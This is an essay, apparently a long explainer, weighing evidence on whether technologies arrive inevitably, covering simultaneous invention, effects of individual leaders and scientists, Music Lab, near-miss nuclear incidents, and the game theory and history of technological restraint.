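Potter examined the roughly 190 inventions from between 1800 and 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. In 105 cases, or 55%, at least one other person had described a plausible mechanism for the invention or made a serious effort to build it. In 72 cases, or 38%, somebody else had succeeded or come close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. More than 30 people in England and Scotland tried to build a reaping machine before Cyrus McCormick first operated his in 1831. The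 rates were similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and didn't clearly change over time.

The 38% is better evidence of replacement than the 55%. The 55% includes cases such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor, which almost certainly couldn't have worked with the materials of the time. Potter tried to leave out copies, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock seems to have developed from a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But it is often impossible to find out what an inventor in 1840 had heard about, and Potter says he must have made some mistakes.

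Even so, 38% is more than ten times the rate for ordinary scientific papers, probably because important problems attract more people. Proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If a rival has a 10% chance each year of making an important discovery, the chance that nobody makes it for 20 years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that there is a lot of redundancy in the major advances in human knowledge, but that the smaller ones that follow from them could easily have been different.

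Some lawyers and historians go further. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writes that almost every significant technology was invented by two or more independent teams at nearly the same time. Potter's count doesn't support "almost every", since he found no rival effort of any kind for 45% of the inventions he counted. Someone else would presumably have come up with some of those later. But Lemley adds that many true one-offs came from an accident or a failed experiment, and there is no particular reason to expect a second person to have the same accident soon.

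Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter replies that his list includes some of these ideas, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiple invention. He calls this weak evidence, because he didn't separate such ideas from inventions that everyone wanted at the time. His list also can't include valuable inventions that nobody has made yet.

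### How long inventions wait

Barnett and colleagues also claim that inventions appear soon after they become possible. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

Potter has since tested this claim on a wide range of inventions, using the AI model Claude to estimate the earliest date each could have appeared. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not have come much earlier. Powered flight, for example, needed a light, strong engine, which didn't exist until about 1880. The earliest feasible date was therefore the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. That delay of about 15 years is short on the scale of human history, but long for anyone trying to influence when a technology arrives.

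The exceptions include reinforced concrete, the stethoscope and general anaesthesia. Mokyr (2001) describes the history of anaesthesia in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, a paper on what might have happened in the history of technology. Chemists first made ether in 1540. In 1799 Humphry Davy suggested that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, and an anonymous note in a scientific journal described ether's effects in 1818. Patients were going through operations fully awake, but no surgeon used ether until Crawford Long removed a diseased toe in Georgia in 1842. Surgeons could have used it earlier without a scientific breakthrough, since doctors had no idea how ether worked even after they started using it.

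Once Long had used ether, others soon followed. Horace Wells used nitrous oxide in 1844, William Morton publicised ether in 1846 and James Simpson discovered the effects of chloroform in 1847. So when several people develop similar inventions within a few years of one another, that doesn't prove the invention came as soon as it could have.

### Societies that developed apart

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Old World and the New had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on grids, used money and the number zero, and lived under kings, nobles and tax officials. They infer from this and similar cases that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

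The resemblances are real, but the sample is smaller than it looks. Spain didn't invent most of these things. Zero, for example, reached Europe from India through the Arab world. The comparison is therefore between two hemispheres, each of which had shared ideas internally for thousands of years. The similarities were also chosen with knowledge of how both histories had turned out, and described broadly enough to fit both.

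Drago answers with cases where societies developed different technologies. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but had no carts or potter's wheels. The Maya built raised, paved causeways up to about 12 feet wide, one of them more than 60 miles long, and carried goods along them on foot. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs. The point about wheelbarrows is weaker than it sounds, because Mokyr lists them among the devices that societies could have built long before anybody thought of them, and Europeans had used wheels for thousands of years before they had wheelbarrows. But that delay makes the wheelbarrow another example of a useful invention that didn't appear soon after its components were available.

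The causeways also count against the claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same order. So does Cahokia, a city in what is now Illinois. Maas's *No True Scotland* mentions it as the centre of a complex, hierarchical society that had no writing.

Societies have also lost technologies. Greek craftsmen in the second century BC built a geared mechanism for tracking the heavens, and Drago says nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for almost as long. These cases show that having a technology once doesn't guarantee keeping it, though they don't show that people in different places invent different things.

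A believer in convergence can say that these societies weren't advanced enough to count. Maas, who writes about the history of technology and the future of AI, finds problems with all the usual ways of drawing that line. If civilisations are defined as societies with monuments, armies and bureaucrats, it is circular to say that all civilisations developed them. Monuments are also an unreliable test, since Neolithic farmers in Britain built Silbury Hill, which is about as old and as large as the pyramids of Giza. Looking for impressive remains favours societies that built in stone. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but they burned down.

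Counting only societies that were on the way to an industrial revolution would require knowing which earlier technologies led towards one. Nobody can say, because historians still disagree about whether it took cheap coal, the printing press, a culture of improvement or something else.

A better reason for giving ancient cases less weight comes from the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, whom Maas quotes. He thought that technical change before capitalism was more contingent because no strong market forces guided it. Firms that compete for profit have to adopt whatever works best, or lose out to those that do. If Heilbroner is right, the absence of carts in Mesoamerica is weak evidence about technology in a modern market economy. But the same is true of the Aztecs' irrigation and street grids, so Barnett and colleagues would lose much of their evidence from isolated societies.

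### What would prove either side wrong

Drago anticipates the reply that the gaps would have closed with more time, and calls it unfalsifiable. Mexico City has plenty of cars today, states have spread almost everywhere, and engineers can make concrete again, which could suggest that the gaps were temporary. But Drago also points out that spreading is different from inventing. Mexicans have cars because people elsewhere invented them, which is no evidence that the Aztecs would have done so if Cortés had never arrived.

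Almost any claim that a technology is inevitable is hard to disprove if it sets no time limit. The Technium, Kevin Kelly's blog about technology, makes a similar point about inventions such as the jetpack and the underwater house. Somebody will eventually build one of almost anything that can be built, so every technology is inevitable in that sense, but few will ever be widely used.

To be testable, the claim that the same technologies would have appeared whoever was at work needs a deadline and a rule for when to start counting. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* suggests counting from when an invention is technically possible and there is a market for it. One could then predict, for instance, that somebody will make nine in ten important inventions within 30 years of meeting both conditions. A long list of cases like anaesthesia would refute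 that prediction. Believers in convergence would also have to decide in advance which inventions count as important. Drago complains that Barnett and colleagues first say that technologies in general emerge once they are possible, but when discussing failed bans make the claim only for technologies that offer a large and quick advantage. Defenders of the narrower claim can always say that if people went without a technology for centuries, its advantage must have been small.

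People who believe in contingency also need to make claims that evidence could refute, because it is easy to imagine history going differently and hard to show that it couldn't have. Clancy proposes a test that could count against either side. It would take the 100 most cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West and count how many contain a result that Americans found independently. A count of 90 would mean that the most important ideas hardly depended on who was at work, while a count of ten would mean that they depended on it a great deal.

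### Inevitable, given what?

Ogburn and Thomas asked, in a passage that Kelly (2010) quotes, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Perhaps it is, but that doesn't show that the railroad and electric motors were inevitable too. Hall and Héroult invented the same aluminum smelting process on different continents, but they relied on the same chemistry and the same knowledge of electricity. Their shared result shows what people with that knowledge were likely to do, but it doesn't show how likely the knowledge was.

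This is Mokyr's main objection to inferring inevitability from multiple inventions. For a technique that depends on some piece of knowledge, the overall probability is

P(technique) = P(technique, given the knowledge) × P(knowledge) + P(technique, without it) × P(no knowledge)

Suppose a technique has a 95% chance of appearing once people understand electricity, and no chance otherwise. If there is only a 20% chance that anybody will understand electricity by a certain date, the technique has a 19% chance. Historians might find a dozen people who invented it independently, but those inventions would be evidence only for the 95% figure.

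Mokyr thinks some of the underlying knowledge was far from certain to be discovered. Chinese scholars understood magnetism well enough to know by the ninth century that a compass doesn't point exactly north, but they don't seem to have discovered electricity, let alone its connection with magnetism. They also lacked the Greek geometry that helped Europeans develop lenses. Chinese craftsmen were soon making microscopes after Jesuit travellers brought European optics in the seventeenth century, so the earlier lack of lenses wasn't due to a lack of interest. Mokyr concludes that without the West, humanity would probably never have had digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

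A few centuries of Chinese history are weak evidence for "never." Mokyr himself compares knowledge of nature to America, which would still have been there if Columbus hadn't sailed, and somebody else would have sailed to it. He doubts that scientific theories are waiting to be found in quite the same way. But the electrical and chemical regularities they describe are the same in Beijing as in London, so it is more plausible that another culture would eventually have discovered many of them, perhaps a thousand years later and in very different terms.

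Even when the necessary knowledge exists, someone has to think of the technique, and then people have to choose it over its rivals. By the end of the First World War, engineers had three workable ways to transmit continuous radio waves, and Mokyr sees no obvious technical reason why the vacuum tube had to win. Before the electric telegraph, France had a semaphore network with 530 stations. In 1820 it could send a message of 100 signals from Paris to Bordeaux in 95 minutes. Mokyr suggests that if nobody had invented the battery, an improved semaphore network might have become the normal way to communicate over long distances, without anyone knowing that a more efficient system was possible.

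How inevitable a technology looks depends on the starting date. Mokyr thinks the rise of Western technology was improbable as of 1400 but not as of 1800, when most of the necessary knowledge and habits of inquiry were in place. This supports Barnett and colleagues on technologies that are only a step or two away, but it weakens their claim about the whole future course of civilisation, because a long sequence of very likely steps can still be fairly unlikely as a whole.

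### The trunk and the branches

One can also accept that an outcome is coming and still care how it comes about. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, agrees with Barnett and colleagues that technology largely shapes society, but compares their prediction to predicting the end of the British Empire. The United States, India, Canada and Australia were all going to become independent sooner or later. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions had to leave their homes. Describing the outcome only as "independence" leaves out most of what mattered to the people involved.

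In the essay *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy first makes the case for strong path dependence, meaning that later technologies depend heavily on which early steps people took. Inventors often combine existing parts, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than anyone can explore them. A hundred components can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. People search these combinations haphazardly, and an idea that gets an early lead, often by luck, attracts more money and talent and pulls further ahead.

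Clancy then gives reasons to think this dependence has limits. Useful combinations may be a small share of all possible combinations, people can discover the same regularities of nature by many paths, and inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. He therefore expects the major technological paradigms to appear eventually in some form, but thinks policy can greatly affect their timing, sequence and details.

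## Do particular people and chance events change the course of history?

If people can influence the timing and details of technology, as Clancy thinks, it may matter a great deal who those people are. Thomas Carlyle wrote that the history of the world is the biography of great men. Friedrich Engels thought that if Napoleon had never lived, somebody else would have filled his place. Tolstoy thought that famous leaders had almost no influence, but also that nobody could ever settle the question.

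This question is hard to settle because history runs only once. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after he died in 1976, but nobody can observe how it would have grown had he lived. Comparing many leaders doesn't solve the problem, because a recession can bring down a government and then end by itself, so that the next leader gets credit for the recovery. Researchers have partly got around this by looking for cases where someone was removed by chance, and by running small social processes several times from the same starting point.

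### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the state of the economy. They found 105 leaders who had died in office between 1945 and 2000. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since economic trouble can motivate an assassin, and 20 others whose effect on economic growth they couldn't estimate. For the remaining 57, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after.

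Economic growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others. The average change was almost exactly zero, as one would expect if the next leader is as likely to be better as worse. But the changes were unusually large, with a variance 31% higher than normal. Jones and Olken calculated that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about 84% of leaders) raises annual growth by roughly 1.5 percentage points. As a check, they pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared, as it should. If leaders made no difference, changes this unusual would still turn up about 6% of the time on one statistical test and 2% on the other, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming.

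The effect of leaders' deaths on growth came from autocracies, where it was about 2.1 points a year across 29 deaths. It was strongest in countries without political parties, although only nine of the deaths were in such countries. The deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, got nearly the same results without relying on deaths. They measured how closely changes in growth between 1876 and 2010 matched changes of leader. Some match will appear by chance, because anyone who governs during a boom will look like a good leader. To account for this, they shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times, keeping each leader's time in office the same length, and measured the match after each shuffle. The real order fitted better than all but three of the shuffled ones. Their estimate of leaders' effect on growth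 was also about 1.5 percentage points a year, and they too found little sign of an effect in countries that had always been democracies.

The usual explanation is that parliaments, courts and parties limit what a democratic leader can do. Berry and Fowler suggest that democracies may also choose leaders of fairly similar quality, so replacing one president with another might change little even if presidents have a lot of power. An important position doesn't guarantee influence. The same test showed no effect of American mayors on local incomes, jobs or crime, and little effect of chief executives on their companies' performance, but it easily detected the influence of sports coaches.

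Suppose a country would normally grow by 2% a year. Ten years under a leader who adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth would make it about 16% richer, an income it would otherwise have reached about seven years later. An autocrat who adds 2.1 points for 20 years would put the country about 20 years ahead. Those years matter a great deal to the people living through them, but they are a small change in a trend that lasts for centuries, unless the leader also changes something more permanent. Jones and Olken's five-year comparisons can't show how often that happens.

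It is also very hard to tell which leaders made the difference. Easterly and Pennings (2025), in *Leader value added*, found that a country's average growth under a leader is mostly useless for measuring the leader's contribution, because luck and the country's own trend overwhelm that contribution. In the 2020 version, they could distinguish only about 45 of 650 leaders' contributions from zero. Seretse Khama, the celebrated first president of Botswana, came top. The most clearly harmful was Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general whose coup in Haiti led to crippling foreign sanctions. Autocrats were not much more likely than democrats to stand out, because growth in autocracies is so erratic that even a large effect is hard to see. A foreign government that wants to back a "good" autocrat therefore has little chance of picking the right one from growth figures.

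### Eight centuries of kings

*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) examines the question over a much longer period. European royal families passed on crowns by birth, whatever the heir was like, and married their relatives so often that some heirs were severely inbred. Carlos II of Spain was the son of an uncle and niece, and because of earlier marriages between relatives, he was as inbred as the child of two siblings. Inbreeding tends to reduce mental ability, but the nobility didn't know this, so differences in inbreeding gave some states abler rulers than others almost at random.

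Ottinger and Voigtländer studied 339 monarchs in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. They estimate that a ruler one standard deviation more capable than average expanded the state's territory by 16% and its urban population by 14% over a reign. Where parliaments or other bodies substantially limited the monarch's power, ability made almost no difference, which fits the findings on modern autocrats.

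The ratings of ability come from Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century historian who might have rated a king as able because his kingdom did well. This possible bias is one reason for using inbreeding, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the king. Woods also believed that marriage within successful dynasties produced better rulers, but this belief would tend to hide the effect of inbreeding rather than create a false one.

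However, land that one ruler gained was often land that another lost. Able and incompetent kings could have changed Europe's borders many times with little effect on how fast the continent as a whole grew or what its people invented. Smith and Gray's *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context* studies such long periods in another way, by adapting Berry and Fowler's shuffling test to pre-modern records.

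### Assassins who missed

On 8 November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near the spot where he had been speaking. The economists who had studied natural deaths used escapes like this one in a second study, published in 2009. They collected 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. They concentrated on attempts in which the attacker fired a gun, set off a bomb or used some other weapon, because whether the leader dies is then largely a matter of luck.

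After an assassination attempt on an autocrat, the country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy if the leader died than if the leader survived. The difference was still visible ten years later. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. Successful assassinations seemed to make small conflicts worse, though they may have helped to end large ones.

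The 13-point gap compares successful assassinations with failed attempts, not with the absence of any attack. An autocrat who survives may use the attack as an excuse to crack down, and the study found signs that failed attempts made democracy slightly less likely, so part of the gap may come from the effects of failed attempts. An average over 59 killings also can't show whether a particular killing, such as that of Franz Ferdinand, caused a war that would not otherwise have happened. A country that became democratic after an assassination might have done so anyway a generation later.

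### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. The researchers used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to identify the small fields in which each scientist had recently worked, then compared these with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

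After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published more. In the 2015 version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues put that increase at 8.6% on average. The new work came mainly from outsiders rather than the star's competitors within the field. It drew on different earlier research and was disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

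Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their power over grants and journals to keep rivals out. They think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. Most of the outsiders entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Fewer came where the star's old collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

Others filled the gap these scientists left, but took the field in a different direction, much as the rival company in the earlier example would have built the same project with different safeguards. Counting papers alone could therefore make the scientists look replaceable. The findings also complicate the idea that great scientists speed up progress, because some promising work began only after a great scientist had gone.

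The effect on science over a century is harder to judge. Outsiders might have had the same ideas ten years later even if the star had lived, and a change of direction in one small field may make no difference to medicine as a whole. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields organised very differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where a few huge teams do most of the research.

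### The same songs in eight worlds

In an experiment called Music Lab, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran a music chart several times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a country's history. More than 14,000 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants could not see what others had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they could see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so any systematic difference between them had to come from who happened to arrive early and what they happened to choose.

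The choices of people who saw no download counts served as a measure of quality. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the top five in quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five in a given world. When the website listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the screen, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

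Salganik and Watts later tested whether quality would eventually determine a song's popularity. They reversed an existing popularity chart, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs gradually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall.

Downloads didn't change a song's quality in these experiments, but an early lead can improve a technology, for the reasons Clancy gives. Luck at the start may therefore matter more for technologies than it did for the songs. However, technologies can also differ much more in quality than songs do. If one engine uses a tenth of the fuel of another, buyers don't need to know what their neighbours chose. So Music Lab is better evidence about close contests, such as the one Mokyr describes between three kinds of radio transmitter, than about whether anyone would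 have invented radio.

### Two officers and two wars that did not happen

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. He later said he hadn't been certain, but that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles.

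Historians agree on most of the facts of the 1983 Petrov incident but disagree about what would have happened if he had reported an attack. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and Russian officials have since said that a launch required confirmation from other sources, including ground radar, which would have detected nothing. These points count against the popular story that he saved the world, which assumes that a Soviet counterattack would have followed automatically. But Soviet leaders seriously feared a surprise attack that autumn and would have had only minutes to decide.

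Petrov's influence also depends on what someone else would have done in his place. He thought that colleagues with a more conventional military training would have passed on the warning. If there was a 50% chance that another officer would have reported an attack, and a 5% chance that the leadership would then have launched missiles, Petrov's presence lowered the chance of nuclear war that night by 2.5 percentage points. That is a much smaller effect than the popular version of the story implies, though still larger than almost anyone else has had in one night.

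The evidence about Vasili Arkhipov is weaker. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the exhausted captain thought war had begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Orlov said the captain calmed down after talking to Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with them, and to the political officer, and then decided to surface. The famous story that three officers voted and only Arkhipov refused goes further than Orlov's account. Some other officers from the same group of submarines doubted that the captain had given that order, but nobody disputes that the Americans were harassing a submarine with a nuclear weapon on board.

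### Do a few moments decide most of what happens?

One argument against Barnett and colleagues, based on cases like these, is that influence is spread very unevenly across people and moments, roughly as a few of the largest earthquakes release more energy than thousands of small ones. On this view, nobody can change much at most times, but occasionally a single decision leads to a very different future. A long history contains many such moments, so it could take many different paths, and the same technologies need not appear in the same order or form.

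Some of the cases offered in support of this argument fit it better than others. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had much less effect in China than in Europe, partly because they needed thousands of characters where a European printer needed a few dozen letters. This is good evidence that an invention's effects depend on the society that receives it. But because a writing system is a lasting condition, the case doesn't show that somebody could have changed the outcome by choosing differently at a particular moment.

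A believer in broad trends can answer that accidents push in both directions and largely cancel out. Suppose a trend adds 2 points a year to some measure of technology, while each year's accidents typically add or subtract 3. Over one year, the accidents usually matter more than the trend. But if each year's accidents are independent of those in other years, their combined effect grows only with the square root of time. After 100 years, the trend has added 200 points and the accidents have typically added or subtracted 30. After 400 years, the figures are 800 and 60.

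This helps explain why the two sides can look at the same history and disagree. The gap between two possible histories grows from about 30 points to about 60, so small accidents do make the future harder to predict in detail. But the gap shrinks from 15% to 7.5% of the total, so the two histories look more and more alike in broad outline.

Accidents cancel out only if one doesn't set off others in the same direction, as early downloads did in Music Lab, and if none is much larger than the rest. If a nuclear war took away 300 points in one night, decades of ordinary good luck would not make up for it.

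Risks of irreversible disaster accumulate instead of cancelling out. A world that goes through ten incidents, each with a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, has only a 60% chance of avoiding war in all of them, and good luck in a later incident can't undo a war that began in an earlier one. If that world avoids war, people looking back will see a smooth trend. Technological progress since 1945 may look like something no individual could have stopped. But if the dangers of 1962 and 1983 were real, it continued partly because a few officers stayed calm.

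The design of institutions and rules also partly determines how much depends on one person. A rule that nobody may launch missiles until separate systems confirm an attack makes any single officer's judgement less important, just as a strong parliament made the king's judgement less important.

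## Can a technology be held back when rivals have reasons to build it?

A government that would rather not build a weapon may build it anyway because it expects a rival to. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe used this competitive pressure to defend technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics had mostly used the term to dismiss claims they disliked, but he thought the idea should be taken more seriously.

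Societies that adopt different technologies compete for trade, territory and security, and those whose choices make them richer or stronger tend to conquer the others, outgrow them or alarm them into copying. Dafoe calls this mechanism *military-economic adaptationism*. Suppose two states start out equal, but one allows a technology that raises its annual growth from 2% to 3%. After a century, its economy will be about 2.7 times as large as the other's. Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism* proposes a similar Marxist theory, in which a higher level of technology improves a society's chances of surviving economic and military conflict.

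The theory leaves room for choice, but mostly at small scales, so a narrow study and a broad one can reach different conclusions and both be right. A historian who studies one ministry over ten years will find officials hesitating, quarrelling and picking designs for odd reasons, while someone who compares many societies over several centuries will mainly see the technologies that survived competition.

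A technology is easier to hold back when competition is weak. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years, though historians dispute how strictly. During that time the country was at peace and no foreign power seriously threatened it. Japan began to rearm soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

### When refraining is stable

*Restraint* is a decision to delay, limit or abandon a technology that one could pursue. Whether rivals can keep it up depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Suppose two states are deciding whether to build a new weapon. The table gives the value of each result to one of them, and the other faces the same choice:

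| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This state refrains | 3 | 0 |
| This state builds | 4 | 1 |

If its rival refrains, a state gets 4 from building and 3 from refraining. If its rival builds, it gets 1 from building and 0 from refraining. Each state therefore does better by building, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

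Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a state that builds alone, and sanctions from other countries would then reduce its payoff by 4. Building alone is now worth only 2 on average, so neither state gains by breaking the agreement first, and mutual restraint is stable. Mutual building is stable too, because a state that expects its rival to build still gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. With these numbers, a state should refrain only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, so mistrust alone can start a race that neither side wants.

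Rivals who expect to go on competing can also punish each other directly. Suppose each state refrains until the other builds, and from then on always builds. In the original table, a state that breaks the agreement gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of the 3 per round it would get by keeping it. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But this works only if the cheated state can catch up, because it cannot punish a rival that has gained a permanent lead.

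Some weapons are hardly worth having even when a rival has them. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme of its own. Even after defectors revealed its full scale to American officials around 1990, the United States did not resume making such weapons. It was probably better off without them than it would have been matching the Soviet programme.

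Restraint gets harder as the number of developers grows. If ten developers each refrain with a probability of 0.9, and decide independently, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Raising that chance to 90% would require each to refrain with a probability of about 0.99. With only three developers, each still at 0.9, the chance is 73%. This is one reason governments try to control who can obtain enriched uranium. Real developers watch one another, so a single defection may set off several more, but a law that binds all ten can hold them back together.

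### A list of paths not taken

This arithmetic does not measure how often restraint has worked. Matthijs Maas has been collecting cases in which people delayed or gave up a technology. He said his list held about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more investigation. His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), argues that people at the time often thought these technologies were inevitable.

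The technologies that have been held back vary widely. Edward Teller, the physicist behind the American hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. A Soviet committee stopped work on an early version of the internet. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft and a plan to surround the Earth with half a billion copper needles that would reflect radio signals. AI Impacts keeps a similar list, which includes the genetic engineering of humans and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

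Some of Maas's cases are delays that nobody chose. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before someone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. People could have had the shuttle earlier, as they could anaesthesia, but its late arrival doesn't show that anyone can resist a technology they know how to build and badly want.

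For each case, then, one has to ask who decided, why they did, and whether the technology would have worked.

Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, according to Verfassungsblog, and abandoned most of them. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its six bombs around 1990.

Governments stopped developing nuclear weapons for different reasons. Sweden had the engineers and reactors for a bomb by the 1960s, but its armed forces also wanted aircraft and ships, the governing party was divided, and many officials expected American help in a war. South Korea gave way in the 1970s when the United States threatened to withdraw support. Argentina and Brazil, each worried about the other's programme, agreed to mutual inspections in 1991. Bombing, war and international inspectors ended Iraq's programme, so Iraq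 itself showed little restraint. In all these cases, everyone knew that the weapon worked because other countries had tested it.

Even so, nuclear weapons exist. Suppose 35 governments each have an independent 70% chance of giving up on building them. Most will give up, but the chance that all of them do is about four in a million. Restraint by most governments reduced the number that have the weapon but didn't prevent it from being built. The governments that did build it have also shown some restraint. They have cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

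**Radiological weapons** scatter radioactive material to poison people or land without a nuclear explosion. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all worked on them and then gave them up. Military planners and officials made these decisions mostly in secret, so public disapproval can't have mattered much.

Death dust was physically possible but awkward as a weapon. The most potent material decays within weeks or months, which makes it hard to stockpile. It also endangers the people who handle it, and producing it took up reactors that could have been making plutonium. All three countries had more useful weapons, so they gave up little by doing without it. American and Soviet negotiators proposed a treaty against it in 1979. Other states never agreed on the treaty, but armies have continued to do without the weapon.

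As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and Chinese scientists later cloned two monkeys after transferring 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. Because the technique worked in monkeys, it may work in humans, though nobody knows how well. Dozens of countries have banned human cloning. Scientists mostly oppose it too, because so many attempts would end in miscarriage or a sick child and because many people object to copying a person.

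Human cloning is in one respect stronger evidence than the nuclear programmes that a technology can be held back, because apparently nobody has done it. But few people have much to gain from it. Most people who want a child have other options, and a government that wanted copies of its best scientists would have to wait 25 years for them to grow up.

### Does restraint work only when it is cheap?

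Barnett and colleagues think we can learn little from such successes about technologies that offer large and quick advantages. They argue that people can restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job for nearly the same price. Cloning would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country a competitive edge, and only one generation has passed since it became feasible. They expect that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it has no substitute and brings benefits quickly.

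Their main example is nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful than any conventional alternative. They add that Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but could not stop Protestantism from growing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a back door for the government, but both efforts failed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

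The rule fits death dust and cloning well. But as with the inventions that people went without for centuries, a defender of the rule can always say afterwards that the advantage must have been small or slow, or that a substitute existed. To avoid this circularity, we have to judge the advantage by what people believed before they decided.

Nuclear weapons are a good test because Barnett and colleagues chose them as an example of a technology that is hard to resist. Sweden's supreme commander argued publicly in 1954 that his country needed them, but Sweden never acquired them. This could still fit the rule if American protection was a substitute for a Swedish bomb, as it probably was for many countries. But governments can create alliances on purpose, unlike natural resources such as coal, and American officials offered protection to allies partly so that they would not build bombs of their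 own. If a security guarantee counts as a substitute, the rule implies that people can make restraint possible by supplying one.

Barnett and colleagues' claim is easier to defend if it is only that somebody will develop such a technology. Examples of countries that gave up the bomb cannot refute that. A clear counterexample would be a technology that several rivals believed would work, that each expected to bring a quick and unique advantage, and that nobody ever built. None of the three cases examined here qualifies.

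The examples of smuggling and encryption concern a different problem, that of keeping a technology from others while still using it, as Britain tried to do with its machines. Such controls often leak, but they can still delay a technology's spread for a long time. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, memorized the design of Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machinery and took it to America in 1789, twenty years after Arkwright patented it. China kept silk-making from spreading west for several centuries after the Silk Road opened, even though silk was extremely valuable.

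A technology seems easier to control when copying it requires something physical, such as silkworms or enriched uranium, than when a file is enough. Training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, but anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it like encryption software.

Barnett and colleagues concede that we may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and say only that we seem unable to forgo it entirely. That is a much weaker claim than their forecast that the technological future is almost fixed.
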